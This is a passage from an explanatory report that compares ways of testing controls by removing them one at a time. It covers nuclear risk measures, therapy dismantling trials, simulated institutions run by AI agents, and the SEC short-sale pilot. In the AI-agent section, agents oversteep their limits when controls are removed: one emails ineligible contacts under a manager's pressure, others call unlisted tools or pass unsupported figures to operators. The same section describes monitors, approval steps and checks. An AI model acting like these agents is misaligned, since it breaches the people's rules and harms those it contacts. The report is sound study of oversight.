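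The nuclear procedure uses single-part tests to list possible cuts, then checks the list by testing those cuts together. This addresses much of the interaction problem with one extra run of the model, rather than a run for every combination. However, if the risk comes out too high, the operator can't tell from the joint test which combination is responsible.

### The advisory committee's warning

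While the NRC was still developing the method, its commissioners asked their independent advisers whether importance measures were good enough for the purpose. The reply, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), is a letter of February 11, 2000. It lists three limitations:

- Analysts usually calculate importance for single items, but a decision may affect a whole group, and the group can matter even if none of its members does.
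- The results depend heavily on the scope and quality of the model. A model that covers fires, shutdown periods or human performance incompletely will distort the ranking.
- The thresholds are partly arbitrary. Some applications call a part highly significant if its RAW is above 2 and its Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005, or if either measure is very high by itself, but others use different numbers. Nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of core damage.

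Scope also matters in the four-component example. The RAW of 2.25 doesn't include the log's value to investigators, so a wider model would give the log a higher score.

The committee also explained why operators needed importance measures, and this matters more for governance than any of the three limitations. It thought that decisions should rest on how each option changes the core damage frequency, but nobody had quantified that change for special treatment. The risk models could show what happens when a valve fails, but not how much more often valves fail when the operator no longer has to meet the special requirements. Operators therefore ranked the equipment and used the ranking in place of a measure of the rules' value. NEI's factor of three to five is an assumption used in place of the missing failure estimate, and NEI considers it very pessimistic for a whole group of parts. Nuclear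 safety has become very good at removing hardware from a model, but its importance measures have not measured what a requirement contributes.

Some operators had already replaced importance measures with Top Event Prevention Analysis, which the committee thought might have advantages for defense in depth, the practice of keeping several independent layers of protection. The method works from success paths, which are sets of working parts sufficient to prevent the accident. Suppose the developer's board will tolerate harm of up to 0.40. The two minimal sets of components that keep harm within that limit are the audit with its log and the sign-off with its disclosure. If the company keeps both pairs, it can lose any one component and still have a complete set. Leave-one-out gives four separate scores that don't show this pairing, so a board that wants one pair as a spare for the other would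 learn more from the list of sufficient sets.

Before the committee's letter, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) had defined importance for any set of parts in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*. One such measure is the probability that the system's status would change if every working part in the set broke. They suggested that a saboteur would find this measure useful, whereas a defender would want to know the effect of making the parts fail-proof. Covering every set is difficult because a model with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and even more groups of three. The two also cautioned that much of the literature assumed independent failures, although failures in nuclear plants often come in sequence or from a common cause.

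In July 2026 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, proposed relying more on risk models. Operators could use model results to help show that a change to a plant doesn't need the NRC's prior approval, and could use a form of quality assurance graded by how much the equipment matters to risk. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, they would also have to consider defense in depth and safety margins. The committee's objections apply here too, but more to ranking single parts than to calculating total risk.

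### Taking therapies apart

Psychotherapy researchers can assign patients to treatments at random, though they have no equivalent of a reactor model. A dismantling trial compares a full treatment with the same treatment minus one component. An additive trial compares an established treatment with that treatment plus a new component. Both are leave-one-out tests, since the rest of the treatment stays the same.

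*Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?* (Ahn and Wampold, 2001) uses a 1996 trial by Neil Jacobson and colleagues as the model of the method. Jacobson's team divided cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression into three parts: getting patients active again, teaching them to cope with automatic negative thoughts, and changing the deeper beliefs behind those thoughts. Patients got the first part alone, the first two, or all three. The groups did about equally well at the end of treatment and later, even though changing the deeper beliefs was the active ingredient according to the theory behind the therapy.

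Ahn and Wampold pooled 27 such comparisons from 20 studies published in the 1990s. They measured the benefit of the extra ingredient by d, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large. The average was −0.20, so patients without the extra ingredient did slightly better, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.54 to 0.15) included zero. Ahn and Wampold found no evidence that specific ingredients produce the benefits of therapy. Their result favored the view that the benefits come from what all therapies share, such as a good working relationship with the therapist and the patient's belief in the treatment.

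*Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) covers 66 studies with 3,244 participants and analyzes the two kinds of trial separately. The table gives the extra ingredient's average benefit for the problem the therapy targeted, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | End of treatment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Additive trials | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.38) |
| Dismantling trials | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |

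Adding an ingredient helps but removing one does no harm, which is odd because the two designs make the same comparison. Extra therapy time doesn't explain the difference, since the benefit was almost identical in the 26 additive trials that gave both groups equal amounts of therapy and the eight that didn't. Part of the gap may be chance. The two averages differ by 0.13 at the end of treatment, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The gap of 0.20 at follow-up is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one that large about one time in 25.

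Bell and colleagues note that researchers add an ingredient because they expect it to help, and often remove one because they suspect it is superfluous. Ten of the dismantling trials tested the eye movements in a treatment for trauma, and many of these seemed designed to debunk them. Researchers' expectations may bias the results, or researchers may be good at guessing which ingredients work. Governance has the same problem, because a legislator who proposes a new audit duty and a company that wants to be rid of one may commission the same comparison while hoping for opposite answers. It would be sensible to ask who chose the component before reading the result.

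### What a null result means

A dismantling trial may find no difference for at least four reasons. The removed ingredient may have no effect. All of the benefit may come from features that therapies share. The remaining ingredients may compensate for the missing one. Or the trial may be too small to detect a real difference.

Ahn and Wampold's result fits an explanation based on shared features, but Bell and colleagues object that a component trial can't establish it, because both groups still receive some specific ingredients and neither receives the shared features alone. They compare such a trial to a cancer trial in which chemotherapy plus radiation works no better than either one alone. No doctor would conclude that the benefit came from the attention of the hospital staff, because chemotherapy and radiation would be redundant in the sense used for the audit and the sign-off. A patient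 who got neither would be much worse off.

Ahn and Wampold argued against the idea that a few potent ingredients were hidden among many inert ones. If they were, the results should have varied between studies more than chance would explain, and they didn't. Bell and colleagues also found little variation. But Ahn and Wampold acknowledged that the statistical test for such variation can be weak when studies are small, and these studies were very small.

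The trials in Bell and colleagues' review had an average of 23 patients per group. A trial of that size has the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size is at least about 0.84, which is larger than the average difference between an active therapy and a placebo (0.48). If one ingredient accounts for half of that difference, or 0.24, a trial needs more than 250 patients per group to have the same chance of detecting it. With 23 per group, it would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in eight. Additive trials found an average benefit of 0.14 at the end of treatment, and detecting a benefit that small would require 802 patients per group. Trials for depression have also been too small. Among those published by the start of 2016, only one came close to the size needed to detect a benefit that would matter to patients.

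Pooling many small trials partly makes up for their small samples. The interval for dismantling trials at the end of treatment has an upper limit of 0.12, which rules out a large average effect. But the average covers thirty trials of very different ingredients, and trials this small could easily have missed large effects of particular ones. Some ingredients may even do harm. Bell and colleagues cite a trial in which patients with panic disorder did better on several measures without the breathing exercises that their therapy normally included. Most of these null results therefore provide almost no information for a decision about one ingredient, and they should not count as evidence that the ingredient is dispensable.

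Timing can also make a useful component look unnecessary. Improvement in therapy tends to come early, so whichever ingredient comes first may get the credit, and one that therapists leave for later may seem to add nothing. An ingredient's benefit may also appear only after treatment ends. In a trial of treatments for bulimia, patients whose behavior therapy included cognitive work seemed to do slightly worse at the end than patients without it. Six months later, 69% of them had fully recovered, against 38% of the others. These figures are uncertain because each group had only 13 patients, but a researcher who stopped at the end of treatment would have rejected the more promising version. A regulator who suspends a requirement for a quarter and then counts incidents could likewise miss an effect that appears later.

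### Testing combinations instead

*Research strategies to discern active psychological therapy components*, a review of 208 studies by Leijten, Weisz and Gardner, lists factorial experiments, dismantling trials and additive trials among seven ways to study a therapy's ingredients. In a full factorial trial with four ingredients, researchers randomly assign each patient to one of the sixteen possible combinations.

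A factorial trial with sixteen groups needs fewer patients than a leave-one-out trial to detect the same effect, which is useful in a field that struggles to fill two groups. With 480 patients and four ingredients, a leave-one-out trial has five groups of 96, one receiving the full treatment and four each missing one ingredient, so each comparison uses 192 patients. A factorial trial has only 30 patients in each group, but 240 patients receive any given ingredient and 240 don't, so all 480 contribute to the estimate for each ingredient. The smallest effect that the trial can detect with 80% probability is about 0.26, compared with about 0.40 for the leave-one-out trial.

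A factorial trial can also measure interactions, which a leave-one-out trial can't. But detecting an interaction, which is a difference of differences, takes four times as many patients as detecting an ingredient's average effect of the same size, so a trial just big enough to detect the average effects will miss most interactions.

The average effect also answers a different question from leave-one-out. It is the benefit of an ingredient averaged over all combinations of the others, including combinations that no one would offer a patient. For the developer's four components the difference is large:

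| | Leave-one-out | Average effect in a factorial trial |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Log | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Sign-off | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Disclosure | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A company that wants to drop its audit and keep the rest would lose 0.12, but the factorial average is 0.24, because half of the combinations have no sign-off to catch what the audit would have caught. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value. It is related to the Shapley value but weights every combination equally. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip note that it equals Birnbaum importance in a system where every part fails half the time. A company with sixteen groups of data can still compare the two that matter for its decision, but that comparison uses only a small fraction of the sample. The factorial design is therefore the better choice for someone designing a mechanism from scratch, but its advantage in sample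 size mostly disappears for someone who wants to remove one part of an existing mechanism, unless interactions are small.

Researchers can also study ingredients without running new trials. *The process and delivery of CBT for depression in adults* pooled 91 existing trials of cognitive-behavioral therapy in a statistical model that estimates the effects of single ingredients and of combinations. Pooling gathers far more patients than any one trial could recruit. But trials that include an ingredient may differ from those that don't in other ways, such as how ill their patients were. Leijten and colleagues want the field to rely more on experiments and less on meta-analyses that look for associations between ingredients and results.

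### What carries over to rules for organizations

The nuclear method depends on an agreed model of how accidents happen, with failure rates for the parts. In governance, nobody has an accepted list of the sequences of events that might lead a frontier developer to release a dangerous model, or a measured probability that an audit would interrupt one. A RAW for a real audit duty would therefore rest on guesses, like the catch rates in the four-component example. Writing such a model down could still be useful, because people would have to say which checks they think back each other up, but its output would not be a measurement.

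Psychotherapy's trials don't need a model, but they do need many cases. Suppose the log cuts the share of dangerous releases that get through from 18% to 8%. To detect that effect with the same 80% standard, a regulator would need about 170 dangerous releases with the log and 170 without it. Detecting the sign-off's larger effect would still take about 24 in each group. Samples of these sizes would be hard to gather because there are few frontier developers, they are hardly independent of one another, and dangerous releases will hopefully be rare.

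Organizations also adapt in ways that valves don't. Installing a second valve doesn't make the first more likely to stick, but an executive may read a file less carefully when an auditor will check it too. A risk model with fixed failure rates can't represent that change. Therapy trials include some adaptation, since a therapist who skips an ingredient usually spends the time on the rest of the treatment, and the trial then compares the ingredient with more of everything else. Similarly, if a company drops its audit and uses the money to hire more safety engineers, a before-and-after comparison measures the audit against the extra engineers, and the result won't apply to a company that keeps the savings.

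The nuclear industry's precautions are easier to adopt elsewhere than its numbers. When an operator has no quantitative analysis of a hazard, NEI's procedure generally classifies more equipment as significant, so protections tend to be kept when their importance is uncertain. Operators must also keep monitoring equipment released from special treatment, with the aim of noticing a rise in failures before it reaches the level assumed in the joint test. A regulator lifting an audit duty could likewise decide in advance what it will monitor without the auditors' help and what result would lead it to reinstate the audits.

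## What happened when controls around AI agents were removed one at a time?

Researchers can run the same organization of AI agents repeatedly with one control missing, which no one can do with a nuclear operator or a clinic. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by searching a database or sending emails. In 2026, several groups built small simulated institutions, most of them around such agents, switched off controls and counted what went wrong. Runs use few enough resources that researchers can test every combination of a handful of controls, but few of the groups did so, and some drew conclusions about combinations they had never run.

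### Four controls at a simulated asset manager

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 invented contacts. An AI agent had to email quarterly results to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 contacts qualified. A manager then sent the agent six messages, complaining that too few people were getting the emails, but never told it to break a rule.

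When the agent's instructions left out the eligibility rules, it emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, and reached as many as 220 people in one run. Voroshilov then added four controls:

- a purpose, which states the task and its limits to the agent at every turn;
- a permission, which stops the search tool from returning ineligible contacts;
- a log, which records what the agent was authorized to do and what it did;
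- a check, which refuses any email outside the purpose just before it goes out.

No run had a breach when all four controls were in place. The table also includes an arm from the main experiment in which the only control was a single statement of the purpose in the instructions.

| Controls in place | Runs with a search beyond the eligible clients | Emails refused by the check | Runs with a breach |
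|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | No check | 13 of 15 |
| Purpose, stated once | 15 of 15 | No check | 4 of 15 |
| Log and check | 15 of 15 | 2 to 12 per run | 0 of 15 |
| Purpose, log and check | 11 of 15 | None | 0 of 15 |
| All four | 0 of 15 | None | 0 of 15 |

Voroshilov concludes that each control is "independently sufficient". The results support this for the check, but almost by definition, because a program that blocks every email to an ineligible person leaves no such emails to count unless it has a bug.

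The evidence for the purpose is weaker. In the arm without the permission, the agent never tried to email an ineligible person, so the check had nothing to refuse and the purpose seems to have been enough. But when the purpose was the only control, there were breaches in 4 of 15 runs. (The abstract reports 2 of 15, which comes from runs with only three messages, and compares it with 13 of 15 from runs with six.) Repeating the purpose at every turn may have made it more effective. The difference could also be due to chance, since a gap as large as 4 against 0 in two groups of 15 would occur about one time in ten if the arms did not really differ.

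Nobody knows whether the permission is enough on its own, because no arm had it without the purpose and the check. The log can't be enough on its own, because it doesn't stop anything.

The ablation covers only four of the sixteen possible combinations, and the permission is the only control that Voroshilov removed by itself. Its leave-one-out value for breaches is zero, but removing the permission raised the number of runs with overly wide searches from 0 to 11. Running the other twelve combinations 15 times each would have taken 180 more runs. An arm with the purpose, the permission and the log would have been especially useful, because it would have shown what the check adds to the rest.

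The arms also differed in how well the agent did its job, which a count of breaches doesn't measure. With only the log and the check, the agent took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 with all four controls, because it kept trying to send emails that the check blocked. In two of the runs with only the log and the check, nobody received an email.

The purpose, the permission and the check all depend on the same written definition of an eligible client, so an error in that definition could get past all three. Voroshilov values the overlap between the controls because it leaves no single point of failure, but that would be true only if the controls failed independently.

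The results may also depend on the firm's records. With one set of invented contacts, the agent followed the consent rule but not the rule about professional investors. With another set, it did not follow the consent rule in any of the 15 runs. Another firm using the same agent and controls could therefore find that a different control mattered most.

Voroshilov designed the controls, scored the breaches without a second rater, and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. Voroshilov discloses all of this in the paper, and the code and logs are public. The paper also describes several errors found during the study, including one in which the scoring program counted refused emails as sent, which reversed the result of the ablation until Voroshilov caught it. At least one error remains. The abstract gives the share of the 220 recipients with no demonstrable consent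 as 94%, but the paper's count is 131, or 60%. The 94% matches the share who were ineligible for any reason.

### Controls that cover for each other

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) comes closer to a full test, using a simulated control room for the Greek power grid. An agent answered operators' questions and proposed actions, with a layer of controls between it and the grid model. The researchers switched off four of the controls one at a time, testing each removal on the tasks that use that control.

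| Control switched off | What got through |
|---|---|
| Check on the format of requests | 18 of 36 malformed requests |
| List of permitted tools | 9 of 9 attempts to use a tool not on the list |
| Operator's approval | 45 of 45 requests that needed approval |
| Limit of five steps per request | 33 of 78 runs went over the limit |

Removing each control made the measure it protects worse and left the other measures unchanged. This doesn't show that the four controls work independently of each other, because no run switched off exactly two of them. The measures are also close to restatements of the controls. For example, removing the approval step means that actions go ahead without approval.

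The effect of removing the list of permitted tools depends on which outcome is measured. Nine attempts got through when the list was removed, but all of them failed because the tools the agent named did not exist, so removing the list caused no harm. Mylonas and colleagues had expected this problem and planted a harmless working tool that was not on the list. That tool ran only when the list was off.

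One experiment tested a pair of controls in all four combinations, with each on or off. The first is a program that turns raw grid data into summaries for the agent. The second checks the agent's answer and withholds it if it contains a number that doesn't come from the data. Each combination had 132 runs, and the table gives the number of runs in which an unsupported figure reached the operator.

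| | Inspection on | Inspection off |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries on | 0 | 1 |
| Summaries off | 0 | 9 |

A leave-one-out test would show no effect from the summaries and an effect of one case in 132 from the inspection, but removing both let through nine cases. Mylonas and colleagues call the two stages complementary because they do different jobs. In the terms used for the audit and the sign-off, they are redundant, with an interaction of −8/132, or about −0.06.

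Even removing the pair understates the effect of the whole layer. When the team removed all the controls at once and kept the same agent, 166 of 273 answers contained unsupported numbers, though on a wider mix of tasks. That also removed a rule that the agent could cite a number only by its label, which no arm tested separately.

The same kind of overlap appears when controls change the agents' behavior instead of blocking it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked teams of nine agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Averaged over five models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's.

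The researchers then added components to the basic team. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by 0.264. A safety document written by the team's manager raised it by 0.152. The two together raised it by 0.318, which is 0.098 less than the sum, so the document added only 0.054 to a team that already had a lead. Some of this shortfall may arise because the share caught cannot exceed 100%. The paper gives no margin of error for the shortfall.

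Among the other additions, a group chat gave a gain of 0.125 that was not statistically significant. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

Srinivasan and colleagues also examined why the lead worked. Agents in a team tested the complete program less often than a single agent did, and were less likely to fix a harm they found. Differences in testing and in finding and fixing harms statistically accounted for 76% of the lead's gain but only 6% of the document's, so the document probably works by making agents more cautious in their own part of the code. Some doubt remains because the model that labeled these behaviors had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

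The experiments used only Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement, and the results varied greatly by task. With Mythos Preview, the team fell short of the single agent by 59 percentage points on the sepsis task but by only 3 on a task of recommending news articles, so a component that closes the gap on the first task would make little difference on the second.

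### The log that changes no outcome

The ablation never tested removing the log on its own, because every arm with controls included it. Voroshilov reports that the log had no effect on any outcome, which is true by design, since the log only records what the agent does. Voroshilov still expects a licensed firm to value the log most, because the firm has to show a regulator that it supervises its agents.

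The uncontrolled runs make this plausible. Each email was well written and reported the right returns, so a compliance officer who read them one by one would have found nothing wrong. The breach was in the choice of recipients, and only the agent's searches showed how it had chosen them. Without a log, the firm could have shown a regulator only the sent emails.

An experiment could test this by measuring the share of breaches that investigators can reconstruct. The investigators would get the firm's files from the same runs, half with the log and half without, and try to work out which rules the agent had dropped and when. Voroshilov could have done this with little extra work, because the research software kept its own record of every run whether or not the simulated firm had one.

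To test whether a log matters, a tester has to keep a separate, private record and switch off only the log that the institution can use. Mylonas and colleagues judged every run from the control layer's audit trail and never removed it, because they would then have had no way to see what happened next.

A log can also affect what people do before any investigation, if they know that someone may read it. Nobody read the log in the simulated firm, and the agent had no job to lose. The experiment therefore left out both ways a log could change what happens, so its null result is not evidence about the effect of a log in a company.

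### Expected and measured losses

Researchers usually have a theory about what each component does, and an ablation tests that theory by removing the component. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) predicted which measure each removal would make worse. They work at the bank Santander's AI lab and tested a model that had to approve, decline, escalate or defer invented banking cases. A deferral should tell a human reviewer what is missing and why it matters.

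When the model had only a written policy to follow, 27% of its deferrals contained almost no useful information. The researchers then added four mechanisms outside the model's control. The first, a set of fixed thresholds called hard gates, decided clear cases without the model. The second rejected explanations that were too short or repetitive, the third generated the options before the model scored them, and the fourth kept a random number hidden from the model until it had finished scoring. The share of nearly empty deferrals fell to 7%.

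The ablation used 300 cases per condition and produced these results:

| Removed | Measure that should get worse | Full system | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on explanations | Share of deferrals that say almost nothing | 0.074 | 0.109 | Worse |
| Outside generation of options | Share of decisions that change when the case is reworded | 0.260 | 0.237 | Better |
| Secrecy of the random number | Sensitivity to the random number | 0.070 | 0.071 | Almost none |
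| Option to defer | Share of files with missing information that the model newly flags | 0.550 | 0.500 | Worse |

Three of the four measures moved in the predicted direction, but the sensitivity to the random number hardly changed and the other two changes are small. The rise from 0.074 to 0.109 is less than the standard deviation of 0.04 that the researchers report for the full system's score. Removing the outside generation of options, which should not have affected this measure, raised it to 0.094. The drop from 0.550 to 0.500 is about three files out of 60, and two of the other removals each caused a drop of about two files. The researchers give no margins of error for the ablation.

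de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González nonetheless conclude that the ablation confirms each mechanism as "individually necessary". For the random number, they point to a 2.9% fall in a different measure, the information content of deferrals. They don't explain why rewording mattered less after the removal that should have made it matter more.

The larger gap is that they never removed the hard gates, which by their own account produced the improvement, partly because the scoring gives full marks to every deferral written by a gate. About 41% of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself were nearly empty, so its own explanations had not improved. The fourth removal took away the option to defer, which is not one of the four mechanisms. The study therefore tested the removal of only three of the four mechanisms, and removing those had little visible effect.

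*Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), an earlier study from the same lab, has a similar problem. It tested attacks on a system that chooses which options to put before a human decision-maker. Attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time against the full system and between 45.3% and 57.3% after single removals. In an arm labeled "compound stress", they succeeded less often, at 42.6%. Exposing the random numbers left the overall rate at 45.3%, yet the researchers write in their discussion that it measurably increased vulnerability to one type of attack. They warn that they had few runs per combination and no full estimates of the variation, so differences of a few points may be noise.

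Two other arms in that study cut the attack success rate to zero because each tightened a constraint so far that the system blocked every option. They would be the best controls in the experiment if successful attacks were the only outcome measured.

Some ablation tables contain no measurements. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that translates an agent's actions into a standard form, so that an approval applies to what an action does, regardless of how the command is written. Its "ablation study" lists five components and the score the system would retain without each: 0.00, 0.50, 0.00, 0.00 and 0.25. The caption defines these as expected scores, and they follow from the design, since a system that can't recognize a disguised command will not catch one.

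Predicting the loss from each removal before an experiment helps a tester decide what to measure and what would count as a surprise, but predictions can't replace results. If the Santander researchers had published only their predictions, all four removals would have looked harmful. Readers of any governance ablation should therefore check whether the numbers came from actual runs, particularly when the author describes a commercial version of the system, as Wang does.

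### One rule in a mining settlement

The largest effect of a single rule comes from a simulated mining settlement in *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026). Saboteurs cut the supports of a mine at night, part of the mine collapses days later, and a tribunal has to decide who was responsible. The inhabitants in this part of the study follow fixed programs rather than using a language model.

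Under the rule, when the reading for a warning sign changes, the settlement's records keep the previous reading, so the tribunal can tell a sudden alarm from an old one. If the alarm is sudden, the examiner looks closely and may find tool marks. Without the rule, every alarm looks old, the examiner doesn't look closely, and an innocent person often gets the blame. The comparison covers 107 verdicts on mine faces that had been sabotaged.

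| | Correct | Unexplained | Innocent person blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rule | 75 | 28 | 4 |
| Without the rule | 35 | 28 | 44 |

Each version ran from the same eleven random starting points, one of which the researchers had studied before. The rule made a difference in that one and in five of the ten new ones. It did not make false blame more common in any of them.

Marsden and colleagues preregistered most of their experiments, fixing the design, predictions and analysis before they wrote the code for the interventions. This comparison was an exception, although the abstract reads as if it were preregistered. The researchers already knew that the rule had repaired a fault at one starting point when they set the procedure for checking whether it would do so at others. The result is therefore a careful replication rather than a prediction that could have surprised them.

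The preregistered experiments contradicted the prediction that a tribunal with worse evidence would give fewer verdicts before it gave more wrong ones. Applying the rule to only some of the readings left the number of unexplained cases at 28 but raised false blame about tenfold. One monitored indicator, which tests whether verdicts have sufficient grounds, even improved at some starting points, so a supervisor watching it would have thought the weaker rule was working well.

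The partial removals also show how testing a component at only one reduced level can mislead. Applying the rule to 75% of readings worked as well as applying it to all of them, with 4 false verdicts out of 102. At 50% there were 39, the same as with no rule. The position of this jump is an artifact of how the researchers reused their random draws, so it doesn't show where a real threshold would lie. But a tester who tried only 75% would have concluded that the rule could be applied less often without harm, and one who tried only 50% would have measured the loss from full removal without knowing it.

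In the second half of the study, the researchers kept the settlement's rules fixed and changed the inhabitants. They removed parts of the inhabitants' reasoning, restarted them in the middle of tasks, fed them false testimony, and replaced them with a language model. The settlement blocked all 5,455 attempts to act on a planted falsehood.

The first half shows what the rule on warning signs does for one kind of inhabitant, and the second shows what several kinds of inhabitant do under one set of rules. Together they don't cover every combination of rules and inhabitants, so they can't show whether the rule would matter as much to inhabitants who reason with a language model. Marsden and colleagues say this clearly and leave testing every combination for later work.

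They also distinguish rules that the experiment tested from rules that were just never broken. The language model claimed 2,581 times to have finished a task, and every claim was true, so the check for false claims had nothing to reject. The same distinction applies to the asset manager, where the check on emails refused nothing in two of its three arms.

### Extra steps that do harm

Removing a component can also improve the outcome. The mining tribunal normally consults the inhabitants' beliefs as well as the physical evidence. Marsden and colleagues tested each of five levels of physical evidence with and without those beliefs. With no physical evidence, the tribunal blamed an innocent person in 60 of 102 cases when it used beliefs, and left all 102 unexplained when it did not.

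The researchers then gave the settlement a truthful eyewitness to each sabotage where one was available. By consulting beliefs, the tribunal made 16 correct identifications that it could not have made otherwise. They conclude that consulting beliefs now had positive value, which is true if the outcome is correct identifications. But with no physical evidence, the tribunal that used beliefs still blamed innocent people in 55 of 107 cases. Whether it was better overall depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with an unsolved case.

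*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when it asked the agents in a failed project to vote on which part of the system had caused the failure. The researchers added three steps before the vote, in a fixed order, and compared accuracy across three models and three sets of failures. Having each agent assess its own work and that of the others raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on average. Letting the agents then read each other's assessments lowered it by 12.9 points, and having them question each other after that changed it by 0.4 points.

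The full procedure was significantly less accurate than private self-assessment and voting in four of the nine settings, and not significantly better in any. It was also about two to six times as expensive where the researchers measured the full cost.

The harm from sharing occurred mostly in simulated trading firms. Their records contained a strange but harmless data feed that seemed to report financial results from the future. Agents who voted privately usually named the true cause. After reading that their colleagues suspected the analyst who used this feed, many kept the true cause in their vote and added the analyst. The analyst then received at least as many votes as the true cause. For two of the models, accuracy fell by 49 points. Sharing had led the agents to make the same mistakes, as can happen when an auditor and an executive rely on the same safety team.

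The small average effect of questioning is misleading because the effect varied widely between settings. Questioning raised accuracy by 30 points in one trading setting, where it undid some of the damage from sharing, and lowered it by 13 to 16 points in all three medical settings. Questioning always came after sharing, so the study can't show how it would affect agents who had not read each other's assessments. The evidence for dropping both steps is stronger because the researchers compared the full procedure directly with the version that lacks both.

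### From agents to people

The researchers in all these experiments have an advantage over regulators because they know what really happened. They can count every ineligible recipient and every innocent suspect without relying on an auditor to find them. They can also replay the same situation with a control removed, so differences between companies don't distort the comparison.

Zero breaches in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, and more runs would bring that figure down. But even a thousand runs of the asset manager would describe only one agent at one invented firm. Mylonas and colleagues make the same point about their 1,416 runs with four models, which all used a single model of one grid. Judging a rule requires testing it across many organizations, and these experiments usually cover only one.

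The simulated institutions also leave out most of the ways people adapt. An agent that starts each run afresh can't learn that the audits have stopped, and none of these studies allows a company to spend the money it saved on something else. The simulated operator in the control room was a test program that approved ordinary requests without checking them. The study shows that the software waits for approval, but not whether a tired engineer would notice that a proposal names the wrong power line.

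Srinivasan and colleagues compare their teams of agents to human groups in which everyone assumes that somebody else will act, but this comparison needs care because the causes may differ. They also note that the agents were following their training, which teaches them to stay within their assigned task. Appointing a safety lead may help such agents because it widens their instructions. People may instead fail to act because they fear a manager or a missed bonus, and giving someone a title would not remove that fear.

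The experiments are better at refuting general claims about controls. One counterexample is enough to show that more review doesn't always improve a decision, or that two controls can matter a great deal together even when removing either one alone has almost no effect. The experiments are also a cheap way to rehearse a test on people. A tester can discover, for example, that the scoring counts refused emails as sent before any real customer is at risk.

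Testing controls on AI agents doesn't require generalizing from agents to people, unless a person is part of the control. A company that wants to know how much the approval step for its own coding agents contributes could test every combination of controls on copies of its real system, mix some dangerous requests in with the ordinary ones, and have its own engineers decide which to approve.

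## What happened when a real rule was lifted for some and kept for others?

In May 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stopped applying a 67-year-old rule to about 1,000 stocks and kept it for about 2,000 others, which served as a control group. All other securities law, including the bans on fraud and manipulation, still applied to both groups, so the comparison tested how removing that one rule affected real traders.

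### A rule against selling into a fall

A short seller borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. In the 1930s many people blamed short sellers for market crashes, and especially for "bear raids", in which traders sold a stock short in waves to frighten its owners into selling too. The uptick rule of 1938 made such raids harder by allowing a short sale only at a price above the last trade, or at the same price if the latest price change had been a rise. If a stock traded at $47.00 and then at $47.04, a short seller could sell at $47.04. If the next trade was at $47.00, the short seller had to ask for at least $47.01 and wait for a buyer. The SEC wanted to let short sellers trade almost freely in a rising market, but stop them from driving a price down step by step or using up all the offers to buy at one price.

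By 2005 the rule had become weak. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2024) points out that the smallest price step had shrunk from 12.5 cents to one cent, and that the rule delayed short sellers by only minutes. Nasdaq had its own, milder price test, which platforms with about 40% of the trading in Nasdaq stocks did not apply. The experiment could therefore show what the weakened rule still contributed, but not what a strict one might do.

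### Every third stock

The SEC started from the Russell 3000, an index of large US companies. It sorted the stocks by exchange, ranked them by trading volume, and took every third one, beginning with the second. Companies had no say in which group they joined, and the two groups were statistically similar beforehand, although the selection was not strictly random. The SEC also published data on short sales during the pilot so that outsiders could check its analysis.

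The SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions Under the Regulation SHO* (2007) compared the groups before and during the pilot.

| Outcome | Effect of suspending the rule |
|---|---|
| Short sales as a share of trading | Higher |
| Shares sold short and not yet bought back | No significant difference |
| Number of shares on offer at the quoted prices | Lower |
| Volatility within the day | Some evidence of an increase |
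| Volatility from day to day | No difference on average |
| Price on the first day | 0.24% lower than for control stocks on the older exchanges, no difference on Nasdaq |
| Returns over six months | Similar, with weak signs of lower prices |
| Sudden price moves that reversed within minutes | More common, but equally so for rises and falls |

The last result is the most informative about bear raids. If the rule had been restraining raiders, suspending it should have produced more sudden falls than sudden rises, but it didn't.

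Diether, Lee and Werner (2007), in *It's SHO Time!*, attribute most of the changes to how the rule had worked. Because short sellers had to wait for a buyer, their orders piled up on the selling side of the market. On the New York Stock Exchange, the imbalance between quoted offers to buy and to sell fell from about 11% to almost zero in the pilot stocks after the suspension, but hardly changed in the control stocks. The gap between buying and selling prices in the pilot stocks widened by about a fifth of a cent relative to the controls. Diether and colleagues concluded that the SEC could safely suspend the rule permanently.

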